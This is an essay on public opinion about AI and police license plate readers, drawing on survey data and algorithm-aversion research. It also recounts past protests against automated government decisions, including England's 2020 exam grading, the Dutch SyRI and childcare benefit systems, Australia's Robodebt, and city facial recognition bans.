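In June 2026 the Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 American adults how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel. It found that 52 percent were more concerned than excited, 9 percent were more excited than concerned, and 37 percent felt both equally, with a margin of error of 1.8 points. The share who were mainly concerned was 37 percent in 2021, according to *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026). It jumped to 52 percent in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release, and has barely moved since. But from 2024 to 2026, that share rose from 39 to 55 percent among adults under 30 and fell from 56 to 47 percent among those aged 50 to 64.

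A worker who expects to lose a job and a driver who dislikes roadside cameras would give Pew the same answer, so we can't tell from the answer what worries people. Job losses are probably a large part of it. In the same survey, 71 percent expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 percent in 2024.

Many Americans who worry about AI still use it, which suggests that they don't simply dislike machines. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that about half of adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from a third in 2024, although Pew had changed its question slightly. Thirty percent of adults said chatbots helped their productivity, and 5 percent said they hurt it.

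Opinions also depend on what the AI is for. *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports on a June and July survey of 1,320 adult citizens by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, which asked about AI's likely effect on 13 areas of life. On medical research, 57 percent expected a good effect and 16 percent a bad one. On personal privacy and data security, only 6 percent expected a good effect and 69 percent a bad one, the worst result of the 13. A general dislike of machines cannot explain this difference, because the same people answered both questions.

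Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 54 percent expected it to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 29 percent of heavy users. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for age, party, education and income. People who already like AI may use it more, so this does not prove that using it reassures them. Heavy users were about as likely to oppose a data center in their area (60 percent) as non-users (64 percent).

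Opposition to local data centers rose from 49 to 61 percent between the center's spring and summer surveys, while expectations about AI barely changed. This fits the view that people who voted against data centers in November were thinking more about their bills than about AI.

Concern about AI also varies widely among countries that use much the same software. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that concern was lower in many of the 24 other countries that Pew surveyed in 2025. In the median country, 34 percent of adults were more concerned than excited, compared with 50 percent in the United States and 16 percent in South Korea. A median of 55 percent trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44 percent of Americans. If distrust came mainly from the technology, these differences should be smaller.

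### When people reject a machine's judgment

Psychologists have tested distrust of machines more directly by asking people to choose between a person's judgment and a computer's. In the best-known experiments, which predate today's chatbots, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (*Algorithm Aversion*, 2015) asked participants to forecast how well business students would do, or how American states ranked by number of airline passengers. A statistical model made the same forecasts more accurately. Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had watched the model work and seen some of its errors were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it forecast more accurately than the person. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made similar mistakes.

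Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found a preference for machines. Their participants made an estimate, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, and then received advice and could revise the estimate. The researchers gave everyone the same number but told some participants that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. They measured the influence of the advice as

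(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

A person who ignores the advice scores 0, and one who adopts it completely scores 1. Participants moved further toward the advice when they thought an algorithm had produced it. This preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm and their own judgment. Professional forecasters relied on the algorithm less than other participants did, which made their estimates worse.

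The two findings are compatible because Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm fail. People seem to start with some trust in software on questions that have a right answer, and to lose it quickly when they see the software make a mistake. This may help explain why stories of drivers held at gunpoint have so badly damaged public trust in license plate cameras, even though human error caused most of the wrongful stops the Institute for Justice collected.

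In 2018 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that participants were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. The result supports letting people correct automated decisions, but a mostly symbolic power to intervene may also win acceptance without making the decisions much better. For example, a city could reassure residents by requiring an officer to approve every alert, even if the officer then approved them all without looking.

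Researchers have since repeated such tests with generative AI. Robert Böhm and colleagues (2023) ran four experiments in which 3,308 Americans read advice on social and personal problems. Participants who knew that an AI had written the advice rated its author as less competent, but they rated the advice itself just as highly and were just as willing to follow it.

All these participants judged advice they were free to ignore. A driver does not choose to have a camera check a license plate and may gain nothing from it, so research on fair procedure is more relevant to drivers. The psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed Chicago residents about their dealings with the police and courts, and argued in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) that people will often accept a decision against them if they think the authorities made it fairly.

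Min Kyung Lee (2018) gave online participants descriptions of workplace decisions made by a manager or an algorithm. They thought both were equally fair at assigning tasks and scheduling shifts, but that the algorithm was less fair at hiring people and evaluating their work. Similarly, *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, by Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia (2022), found that people thought an AI judge was less fair than a human one. The gap shrank when the AI judge held a hearing and gave a decision people could understand. Participants preferred the human judge mainly because they expected a human's decision to be more accurate and thorough.

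These findings suggest that better procedures could overcome much of the resistance to automated decisions. But a driver flagged by a camera gets no hearing or explanation before the police stop the car.

### Doubts about the government

Police departments usually operate license plate cameras, and they are part of the government, which also has to regulate AI. In Pew's February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults, 67 percent had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62 percent in 2024. Gottfried and colleagues, who count independents with the party they lean toward, report that the party with less confidence in 2024 had more in 2026.

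| Little or no confidence in | Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 62% | 70% | 54% |
| | 2026 | 67% | 61% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| | 2026 | 59% | 53% | 65% |

The obvious explanation for the reversal is that Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president between the two surveys. People seem to be judging the officials in power more than the technology or the agencies' permanent staff. But 61 percent of Republicans still had little confidence in a government their own party led, so a change of president would probably move much of the distrust from one party to the other without ending it.

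Some of this distrust has little to do with AI. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) reports that fewer than half of American adults trust information from government agencies, on any subject. Pew's question also combines several doubts. A person might think that officials lack the expertise to regulate AI, that the companies have bought them, or that they would abuse the power. Hiring more technical experts would address only the first of these doubts.

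People can distrust the government and still want it to regulate more. In Annenberg's summer survey, 68 percent said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 80 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans. If that figure and Pew's 67 percent are both right, at least a third of Americans want more regulation from a government they don't trust to do it well. In Annenberg's spring survey, 52 percent preferred the federal government to the states as the leader on AI rules, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*. Supporters of a national regulator will have to deal with both the demand for regulation and the distrust of government.

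People also worry about what officials would do with surveillance. In YouGov's *Privacy and Government Surveillance* (2026), a June survey of 1,003 adult citizens, 72 percent were at least somewhat concerned that the government could use surveillance powers against its political opponents or to suppress dissent. Four in five wanted the government to disclose when and how it uses AI to make decisions. Fewer supported banning police facial recognition, with 43 percent in favor and 35 percent opposed.

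YouGov also asked when the government may monitor a citizen's location with GPS data, which is similar to a plate reader's record of a car's movements. Six percent said always, 22 percent said never, and 60 percent said only when the person was under investigation for a crime. That 60 percent could accept a camera that looks for a stolen car, but storing sightings of every driver would violate their condition. Their view is close to the Electronic Frontier Foundation's objection to collecting data on everyone, although most respondents would allow the tracking of suspects.

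Support for surveillance also depends on who is being tracked. In the same survey, 75 percent accepted government monitoring of suspected terrorists' online activity, compared with 34 percent for people who attend protests and 24 percent for US citizens in general. In an earlier YouGov survey (2025) of 8,832 adults, 42 percent said Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) should use plate reader data to track undocumented immigrants, and 42 percent said it should not. So a rule against immigration searches would reassure some residents and annoy others. Rules that protect people the police don't suspect of anything, such as fast deletion of data, probably have a better chance of winning support from both sides.

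### Polls on license plate readers

In August 2026 YouGov found that 46 percent of Americans opposed license plate readers and 38 percent favored them, which a post on the Privacy Forum email list described as a reversal from a year earlier. The shift came after months of news about police misuse, while the cameras themselves had changed little, which suggests that people were reacting to how officers used them.

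The National Policing Institute's *What the Public Thinks About License Plate Readers* describes a larger gap. The institute, a nonprofit that studies policing, surveyed 1,435 adults and found that 54.4 percent opposed police use of the readers in their community and 34.6 percent supported it. But when asked what agencies should do with existing programs, 44.8 percent chose to continue them with new restrictions, 15.6 percent chose to keep them as they were, and only about a third wanted to end them.

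If 54.4 percent oppose the cameras and 60.4 percent would keep them, at least 14.8 percent of respondents must hold both views. That is more than a quarter of the opponents. Some may dislike the cameras but see removal as too drastic, and others may accept them under better rules. A council would overestimate the demand for removal if it counted only the opponents, and could wrongly conclude that people are satisfied with the program if it counted only those who would keep it.

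The institute asked about separate purposes, and acceptance varied too widely for a single question to capture. Finding missing or abducted children was acceptable to 88.3 percent, and more than 80 percent accepted investigating violent crime and recovering stolen cars, but only 17.7 percent accepted monitoring protests. The camera and the police department would be the same in each case, so the differences reflect the use. This is a problem for cities because a network installed to find children also records the cars parked near a protest.

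Trust in the police reduces opposition to plate readers but does not eliminate it. Of the respondents who rated their local department in the top third for fairness and respect, 31.6 percent still opposed the readers, according to Police1. They may worry about other agencies that can search the data, or object to the collection itself. In the whole sample, 21 percent said police should not collect plate data unconnected to a crime, an objection that audits and training programs would not resolve.

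Most other respondents could accept some rules. Just over half said police should delete data unconnected to a crime within 30 days. Asked about their department adopting the safeguards they had chosen, 57.5 percent said their support would rise and 2.9 percent said it would fall. But people are poor at predicting their own reactions, and respondents were imagining safeguards that worked. A resident of Pflugerville, where settings failed to keep out hundreds of agencies, might answer differently.

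Flock's new rules have had a mixed reception. CivicScience (2026), a polling company, found that 52 percent of adults with an opinion supported requiring a case number for every search, while 43 percent supported cutting retention from 30 days to seven, the same share that supported canceling contracts entirely over privacy concerns. News 12 New Jersey's *Drivers in Wayne in on Rutgers-Eagleton Poll* (2026) reports on a poll of 1,400 people that found New Jersey residents split on plate readers. In that poll, 66 percent wanted police to delete all plate data after six months. Six months is a far weaker limit than seven days, so a majority can support a limit that would leave most police departments' practice unchanged.

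### Why the vendors' polls look so different

Surveys from companies that sell cameras show much more favorable views. 98.3 FM The Word's *Public aid or public worry?* reports that a survey of 1,000 adults by Hanwha Vision America, a camera maker, found 77.9 percent in favor of license plate readers. LiveView Technologies (LVT), a Utah company that sells security cameras, paid the Harris Poll to survey 2,089 adults, and 94 percent said they would expect nearby cameras to help solve the case if they became crime victims in a public place (TechBuzz News, 2026).

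*What the Flock?* (2026), from the progressive polling project Navigator Research, is at the other end. Its survey of 1,000 registered voters found that opposition to police use of Flock cameras exceeded support by 23 points, with 17 percent unsure, which implies about 53 percent against and 30 percent in favor. The table compares the polls.

| Poll | Sample | What respondents had to answer | Result |
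|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, August 2026 | US adults | Whether they favor or oppose the readers | 38% in favor, 46% opposed |
| National Policing Institute | 1,435 adults, opt-in online sample | Whether they support police use in their community | 34.6% in favor, 54.4% opposed |
| National Policing Institute, same survey | The same | What agencies should do with existing programs | 60.4% keep, most of them with new restrictions |
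| Navigator Research | 1,000 registered voters | Whether they support police use of Flock cameras | About 30% in favor, 53% opposed |
| Hanwha Vision | 1,000 adults | Whether they support the readers, with or without strict rules | 77.9% in favor |
| LVT and the Harris Poll | 2,089 adults | Whether they would expect nearby security cameras to help if they were crime victims | 94% yes |

The samples explain little of the difference. A random sample of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points, while these results differ by 40 points or more. Harris surveyed more people than the policing institute, whose own sample is not ideal because it used volunteers from an online panel. Timing may matter somewhat, because LVT published its results in June, before the worst of the summer's stories about police misuse.

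The 77.9 percent support in Hanwha's survey includes 34.8 percentage points from people who would accept the readers only with strict rules and oversight. Without them, support is 43.1 percent, close to YouGov's 38 percent. In a poll that offers only support or opposition, people who want strict rules may choose opposition because most towns do not have them. The same person could therefore count as a supporter in Hanwha's survey and an opponent in the policing institute's.

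LVT's 94 percent comes from a question about what respondents would expect security cameras in general to do if they were victims. Someone could expect a camera to help and still think that the town should not have it. The company's other findings are less one-sided. *Survey Shows Strong Support for Security Cameras and ALPR in Public Spaces* (Boucher, 2026), published on LVT's own website, reports that the public also expects visible signs, clear retention policies and accountability. KSL covered the same poll under the headline *Americans support targeted AI surveillance, oppose 'indiscriminate' monitoring*, which opponents of license plate readers could cite.

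Other groups with an interest in the result also ask about specific situations. The Seattle Metro Chamber of Commerce commissioned a poll that found strong support for surveillance cameras "in certain public safety situations", according to KIRO 7's *Poll Shows Broad Support for Seattle Surveillance Cameras* (2026). The policing institute got similar majorities when it asked about violent crime and missing children. These answers are probably sincere, but a camera installed for those situations also operates in all the others.

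Opponents can write slanted questions as well. Navigator Research asked whether fighting crime should require "constant surveillance" of everyone and collecting information on "millions of innocent Americans", and 55 percent said it should not, only about two points more than opposed the cameras in its plain question. The policing institute gave respondents accurate but one-sided arguments about the readers, which moved their policy preferences by 4.4 points in one direction and 3.0 in the other. Persuasive wording alone seems to matter much less than changing the subject of the question.

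### Distrust of the companies

Much of the populist argument is about ownership, but in Pew's February survey more people doubted the government than the companies. While 67 percent doubted the government, 59 percent had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Doubt about the government had risen since 2024, but doubt about the companies had not. The two parties had agreed about the companies two years earlier, but Republicans had since come to trust them more and Democrats less. This change looks more like a reaction to the companies' ties with the Trump administration than to their behavior, though Pew did not ask people for their reasons.

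The comparison with government is imperfect because Pew asked whether the government could regulate effectively but whether companies would act responsibly. A person might think a company honest but the government slow, or trust neither and blame the company more. Many people also expect companies to protect them from the government. In YouGov's June survey, 62 percent said technology companies have a greater obligation to protect customers' privacy than to help the government fight terrorism and crime, and 20 percent said the opposite. This expectation is harder for Flock to meet because its customers are mostly police departments, and protecting drivers can mean refusing what those customers want.

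People worry more about the cameras' surveillance than about who profits from it. Navigator Research asked respondents to choose their three main concerns from a list of eight. A third chose the collection of information on people who are not suspects, a third chose collection without consent, and 32 percent chose the government's ability to track where people go every day. Black and Hispanic respondents most often chose access by hackers or other unauthorized people, at 38 percent each. Replacing Flock with a better vendor could reduce the risk of hacking, but it would not address the three most common concerns, because the city would still be recording people who are not suspects and have not consented.

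Distrust of the owners may matter more for frontier AI, because nobody outside the companies operates the most powerful models before release. But general questions about AI companies cannot show how many people would object to the same systems if they were publicly owned. Pollsters could test this by describing the same system to two groups, telling one that a private company runs it and the other that a public agency does. Logg and colleagues used this method when they changed only the supposed source of the advice they gave participants.

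## How earlier protests against automated decisions ended

Before the fight over license plate cameras, protesters in England, the Netherlands, Australia and several American cities had made governments give up automated systems. Pupils in England succeeded in four days, while Australians whom the government had wrongly billed for welfare debts waited more than eight years after the first protests for a final settlement. Some campaigns only ended the use of one system, while others also led to a public body or legal rule that applied to later systems.

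### England's exam grades

The British government cancelled school exams in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Pupils still needed grades in their A-levels, the exams at 18 on which most university places depend. The education secretary, Gavin Williamson, told England's exams regulator, Ofqual, to keep the spread of grades similar to earlier years. Teachers sent in an estimated grade for every pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject.

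Ofqual used a formula to decide how many of each grade a school could have, and teachers' rankings of their pupils to decide who got them. In larger classes, the teachers' own grades did not count. Accepting those grades would have given an A or the top grade, A*, to 37.7 percent of entries, up from 25.2 percent in 2019, according to Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020). Some schools were also more generous than others, so a pupil with an optimistic teacher would have beaten an equally good pupil with a strict one. Ofqual trusted the rankings more because research suggests that teachers are better at comparing pupils than at predicting their results.

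For each subject and grade, the formula was

P = c + r(q − p).

P is the share of the 2020 class that could get that grade or a better one, and c is the share of the school's pupils who did so over the previous three years. The rest of the formula adjusts for the ability of the 2020 class. Ofqual used pupils' exam results at age 16 to predict their grades, based on how pupils with similar results across the country usually did in the subject. The predicted share is p for the school's earlier pupils and q for the 2020 class, so a class with better earlier results than its predecessors gets more high grades. The factor r, between 0 and 1, shrinks the adjustment when some pupils' earlier results are missing.

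In Ofqual's example, 6.7 percent of a school's past pupils had received an A*. Based on their earlier exam results, 6.5 percent of the 2020 class were expected to get one, compared with 5.2 percent of the past pupils. Ofqual had earlier results for 89 percent of the 2020 class, so it added 89 percent of that 1.3-point difference to the school's past share, giving 7.9 percent. In a class of 35 that is 2.8 pupils, so the top three in the teachers' ranking got an A*.

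Suppose another school enters 20 pupils for a subject in which nobody there has received an A* for three years, so c is 0. Nineteen of them are much like the school's earlier pupils. The other is the best in the class, with results at 16 that put her in the top tenth of the country. In Ofqual's example data, 36.1 percent of such pupils get an A*. But the formula spreads her chance across the whole class, so she raises q by only about 1.8 percentage points. Even if r is 1, P is about 1.8 percent, or about a third of a pupil in a class of 20. That rounds down to zero, so nobody in the class gets an A*. At a school where three in 20 usually got an A*, she would have received one if her teachers had ranked her first.

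A later step moved some pupils near a grade boundary to keep the national totals on target, but it was not designed to find pupils like her. Ofqual's *Standardisation of grades in general qualifications in summer 2020* describes a real class of 12 in which the teachers gave the top pupil an A* and the next one a C. The formula allowed the class two Bs and nothing higher, so the top pupil dropped two grades and the second rose from a C to a B. The teachers had been only slightly generous overall, and Ofqual conceded that the difference "appears anomalous".

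The formula could also create failures. FFT Education Datalab's *A-Level results 2020* (2020) describes a class of 27 at a school where nobody had received a U, the failing grade, in that subject in the previous three years. The formula predicted a U for 2.3 percent of the class, or about 0.6 of a pupil, so one pupil received a U even though nobody had taken the exam.

Across England, the process lowered about 39 percent of the teachers' A-level grades, or some 280,000. Most of these fell by one grade, and 3.5 percent of all grades fell by two or more. Small classes, which fee-paying independent schools often have, did better because Ofqual thought its statistics were unreliable for them and gave more weight to the teachers' grades. The share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points at independent schools, 2.0 points at state comprehensives and only 0.3 points at sixth-form and further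 education colleges.

Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, defended the process in the House of Commons Education Committee's *The Impact of Covid-19 on education and children’s services* (2020), saying it had reduced private schools' advantage compared with the teachers' unadjusted grades. If he was right, the grades protesters wanted would have favored private schools even more. But pupils compared their results with the grades they had expected, and a fairer result nationally did little to console those who had lost university places.

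Ofqual knew about the problem with strong pupils at weaker schools before it released the results. It tried to identify these pupils by looking for unusually good earlier results or unusually high teacher grades, but the two methods mostly picked out different pupils. It decided to rely on appeals instead. Halfon (2020), writing as chair of the Education Committee in the letter *Cancellation of 2020 exams and 2021 exams series*, criticized Ofqual for not warning MPs. The committee had asked Ofqual in July to publish its model so that outsiders could test it, and Ofqual had refused. The Royal Statistical Society had offered to help, but it and Ofqual could not agree on confidentiality terms.

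Halfon said the model predicted the exact grade for about 60 percent of pupils. Ofqual considered this about as inconsistent as ordinary exam marking, although its comparison assumed that teachers had ranked everyone correctly. Taylor explained why the public saw it differently. If 1,000 pupils each have an 80 percent chance of an A, about 200 will miss it in a normal year, but they will have sat the exam. The formula denied pupils the A without giving them a chance to earn it. Taylor said the basic mistake was "to believe that this would ever be acceptable to the public". This fits research on fair procedure, in which people accept a bad result more readily when they have had a hearing.

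### Four days in August

Pupils received their results on Thursday, August 13. Some protested outside the Department for Education in London the next day, CNN (2020) reported. Curtis Parfitt-Ford, an 18-year-old from a west London comprehensive, threatened to sue with help from the campaign group Foxglove. According to Leigh Day's *Government announces u-turn over A-level grading* (2020), his lawyers argued that Ofqual had ignored relevant evidence, such as teachers' predictions, and used irrelevant evidence, such as a school's past success. Conservative MPs also pressed the government, and The Independent quoted the party's former leader, Iain Duncan Smith, calling for it to drop the algorithm. Scotland had abandoned a similar scheme two days before England's results.

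Ministers tried to save the formula by letting pupils appeal on the basis of their mock exams, practice tests that schools set in different ways and at different times. Ofqual published rules for these appeals on Saturday afternoon. Williamson telephoned that evening to object, and Ofqual took the rules down at around 11 p.m. Taylor said the appeals would probably give 85 to 90 percent of candidates their teachers' grades anyway, but that a few candidates could not use them. On Monday, August 17, Ofqual announced that pupils would get their teachers' grades, or the formula's grades where those were higher.

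No court ruled on the grading formula. The protests and the legal threat mattered, but the government was also running out of time to fill university places and had no workable appeals system. Hundreds of thousands of families had learned on the same morning exactly which grades they had lost, whereas drivers whose movements are stored in a police database rarely know they have been affected.

The victory had drawbacks. Halfon reported that pupils felt cheated if their schools had moderated teachers' grades more strictly than others had. When the pandemic stopped exams again in 2021, Williamson said that he would trust teachers rather than algorithms, and the share of top grades rose further. The protest did not lead to a public body to check the next formula. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *OSR publish review of the approach to developing statistical models* warned that public bodies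 would now avoid useful statistical models for fear of a backlash.

British government departments now have to publish records of the algorithms they use. *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, an account of the policy on OECD.AI, reports that they had released 125. The exam protest was at most one of several causes of the policy. Publishing a record also does not stop a department from using a bad formula.

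### The Dutch fraud systems

Opponents of System Risk Indication (SyRI), a Dutch fraud detection system, won in court. SyRI linked personal data from different government agencies and flagged people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states* describes how the authorities aimed it at poor and marginalized neighborhoods. The government kept the risk model secret, so residents could not find out what made a person look suspicious.

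Several civil society groups and two private individuals sued the Dutch state over SyRI, and the Netherlands Trade Union Confederation joined them, according to The Hague District Court's judgment, *ECLI:NL:RBDHA:2020:1878* (2020). The government argued that the law already had enough privacy safeguards. Philip Alston, the United Nations special rapporteur on extreme poverty, told the court in a brief that the system threatened human rights, "in particular for the poorest in society", the American Society of International Law reported. Rotterdam and several other cities stopped using SyRI in 2019 under pressure from the lawsuit, according to Privacy First, a campaign group involved in the case.

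On February 5, 2020, The Hague District Court ruled that the SyRI law violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life (summarized in the court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*). The judges accepted that the state may use new technology against fraud, but found the law too opaque for anyone to check how the system chose people. The government did not appeal.

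The court struck down only the law behind one system, SyRI, though Privacy First says it ordered the government to stop profiling citizens through large-scale data analysis. Rotterdam went on using a separate model to score its welfare recipients until 2021. In 2024 the Dutch parliament adopted a law, nicknamed "Super SyRI" by critics, that lets agencies pool data for several purposes. The ruling still affects such laws because the government has to expect a judge to ask whether people can check how a system works, though a judge can do so only after somebody sues.

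The childcare benefits scandal, often confused with SyRI, involved a different system and did far more damage. The Dutch tax administration paid parents an allowance toward childcare and checked later whether they had been entitled to it. From 2013 it used a risk-scoring model to choose which applications staff would examine. Amnesty International explained in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the model treated lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of higher risk.

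Under an all-or-nothing rule, officials often reclaimed a whole year's allowance from a family over a missing signature or a small unpaid fee. Some parents owed tens of thousands of euros and lost their homes or jobs. At least 26,000 parents were victims. The model helped decide whom officials examined, but the officials applied the rule themselves, and the highest administrative court upheld it until October 2019. A more accurate model would have sent fewer innocent parents to the officials, but a paperwork error could still have led officials to financially ruin a parent.

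Parents had little success alone. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer, took up their cases, and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept asking for documents. From 2018, reporters at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL published what officials had known. A parliamentary inquiry issued its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020, and Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government resigned the following month.

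The political punishment was brief, as Rutte's party came first in the election two months later and he led the next government. But the scandal led to more changes than the SyRI ruling did. The government offered wronged parents at least €30,000 each, and the data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million for unlawfully using nationality data. The government opened a public register of algorithms in 2022, and in 2023 the authority set up a unit to coordinate the supervision of algorithms across the country.

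### Robodebt

Australia's welfare agency produced false debts with a simpler calculation. From 2016 it compared the income people reported while on benefits with their tax records. Benefits depended on what a person earned in each two-week period, but the tax records gave only a yearly total, which the agency's system divided evenly across the year. If the result was higher than the person had reported, the system treated the difference as evidence of a debt.

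Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 every two weeks for half the year, then loses her job and spends the other half on benefits with no income. She reports this truthfully. Her yearly income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 for each two-week period, so the calculation implies that she hid A$1,000 in every period when she was on benefits. The agency asks her to prove otherwise, perhaps with payslips from years before, and bills her if she cannot. All the data are accurate, so checking the records for errors would not help her.

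Recipients started sharing their stories online around the end of 2016 through a volunteer campaign called #NotMyDebt. In its later response to an inquiry, the Australian Government counted 220,439 reviews before 2017 and 928,751 in two later phases, so about four in five took place after the campaign began.

The protest was slow to work partly because the debts reached people one at a time. Many recipients were poor, and some paid because they assumed the government must be right. Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in 2017 that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The tribunal did not publish such decisions and the government did not appeal, so other recipients rarely learned of them. When one woman sued in 2019, the government cancelled her debt, which made her case pointless. It conceded in another test case that November, and the Federal Court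 declared the debt unlawful.

The law firm Gordon Legal then brought a class action. According to the *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024) by APRA, Australia's financial regulator, the government settled the case in 2020 and reduced to zero every debt that relied on averaging. Prime Minister Scott Morrison apologized that June. The settlement was worth A$1.8 billion, but SBS, an Australian broadcaster, reported that most of this sum cleared unlawful debts, leaving relatively little to compensate people for what they had gone through.

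Labor won office in May 2022 and set up a royal commission, which can compel witnesses and documents, under the retired judge Catherine Holmes. According to Schneider's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, Holmes's July 2023 report called the scheme "crude and cruel" and found that it had conflicted with social security law from the start and that officials had known this. The scheme was supposed to save money, but the commission found that it cost the government a net A$565 million, according to *Robodebt*, a page by the Australian Greens, who had opposed the scheme. The page puts the number of people affected at 453,000.

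Gordon Legal used the commission's evidence to reopen the victims' case, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation. If the compensation were shared equally among all 453,000 people, each would get about A$1,050.

To prevent a repeat, Holmes recommended that a new or existing body monitor automated decisions by government agencies, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. The government accepted all her recommendations, at least in principle. The body would audit systems for fairness and bias as well as technical faults, according to UTS's *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response*. The government also set aside money to develop a legal framework for automated decisions, according to the Department of Social Services' *Government response to Robodebt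 Royal Commission*. Refunds had already been made, but in November 2024, 16 months after the report, the government was still consulting the public about what the framework should contain.

### City bans on facial recognition

American campaigners tried to stop facial recognition before it spread. The software compares a face in a photograph or video with a database, such as police mugshots, and returns possible matches. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs were wrong up to 34.7 percent of the time for darker-skinned women, but never more than 0.8 percent of the time for lighter-skinned men. The study did not test identification, so it did not measure the risk of a false match, but it gave campaigners strong evidence that companies were selling software that worked much worse for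 some people.

San Francisco's supervisors voted 8–1 in May 2019 to ban the city's police and other departments from using facial recognition. Somerville, Oakland and Berkeley followed that year. The next big wave of bans came in 2020, after police in Minneapolis murdered George Floyd and news emerged that Detroit police had arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, because of a false match. Boston's council voted unanimously for a ban that June. In September, Portland, Oregon, banned the software for city departments and for private businesses in places open to the public.

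Few of these police departments relied on facial recognition, so the bans had little effect on their work until violent crime rose. New Orleans banned the software in December 2020 and in July 2022 let police use it again to investigate violent crimes. In 2021 Virginia's legislature barred local police from using it without specific permission, and a year later it allowed a list of uses and set a minimum standard of accuracy. In March 2024 San Francisco's voters kept the facial recognition ban but approved a measure that let police try other new surveillance tools for up to a year before seeking the supervisors' approval.

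Some police departments also got around the restrictions. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers in Austin and San Francisco, which had banned their own police from using face recognition, had asked neighboring agencies to run searches for them, much as Austin's officers later did with license plate data. In 2025 the newspaper found that New Orleans police had received live face-recognition alerts from a private camera network for about two years, although the rules that replaced the city's ban allowed only searches for particular suspects.

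Detroit never banned the software. Williams sued, and the city settled in 2024, agreeing that police would no longer arrest anyone based on a face match alone. The city also had to review past cases in which police had used the software to obtain an arrest warrant. Because a federal court can enforce the agreement for four years, its rules are harder for officers to ignore than a policy the department wrote for itself.

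### Oakland's commission and its imitators

Protests against a planned surveillance center in Oakland, California, led to a permanent privacy commission. In 2013 the city planned to use federal port-security money for a Domain Awareness Center, which would bring camera feeds and other data from across the city into one room. Residents packed council meetings, many of them alarmed by Edward Snowden's disclosures about the National Security Agency that summer. In March 2014 the council restricted the center to the port. It also appointed residents to write a privacy policy for the center, and in 2016 it replaced that group with a permanent Privacy Advisory Commission.

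A 2018 ordinance requires departments to publish a proposed policy and a report on likely effects before they buy or use a surveillance tool. The commission reviews both documents in public and advises the council, which decides. Departments must report on their use of each tool every year, and residents can sue over violations. The ACLU promoted similar laws across the country, and roughly two dozen cities and counties have adopted one, though the details vary a lot.

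No national body tracks how well cities follow these ordinances, so the evidence comes from individual places. It is mixed at best.

Some departments do not recognize what they have to disclose. *Municipal Surveillance Regulation and Algorithmic Accountability* (Meg Young, Michael Katell and P. M. Krafft, 2019) found that, under Seattle's law, city employees in some notable cases did not recognize that tools relied on algorithms or machine learning. New York's weaker law requires the police to publish a policy for each tool but gives the city council no power to refuse one. In 2022, the police department's inspector general found that many of the policies used general, repetitive language that gave the public little information.

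Councils can also overrule their advisers. Neither San Diego's privacy board nor Oakland's commission has a veto. In 2023, San Diego's board opposed a plan for streetlight cameras and license plate readers, but the council approved it and later narrowed the ordinance that had created the board's role.

Lawsuits have had uneven results. San Francisco police watched the 2020 protests live through a business district's private cameras without the supervisors' approval. Three protesters sued under the city's ordinance, and in 2022 a judge ruled for the city. Oakland Privacy, a group that grew out of the campaign against the surveillance center, had more success in nearby Vallejo, where a judge found that the city had broken a state law by buying a device for tracking cell phones without publicly adopting a privacy policy for it. Brian Hofer, who chaired Oakland's commission for years, has also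 sued Oakland over its license plate data.

The ordinances therefore seem better at making purchases public than at controlling what officers do afterward. That is still useful, because residents can argue about a tool before the city has paid for it. When Oakland was planning its surveillance center in 2013, no ordinance required the city to publish such a report.

### What each route left behind

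| Case | Who objected | What forced the change | What replaced the system | Lasting oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England's exam grades, 2020 | Pupils, parents, teachers, some government MPs | Four days of protest, a legal threat and a failed appeals plan | Teachers' grades | None that came directly from the protest |
| SyRI, 2020 | Civil liberties groups, a union federation, two individuals | A court ruling | Other data-sharing and risk systems | A legal precedent |
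| Dutch childcare benefits, 2018–2021 | Parents, a lawyer, two members of parliament | Journalists and a parliamentary inquiry | Compensation and a less rigid repayment rule | Algorithm register, supervisory unit |
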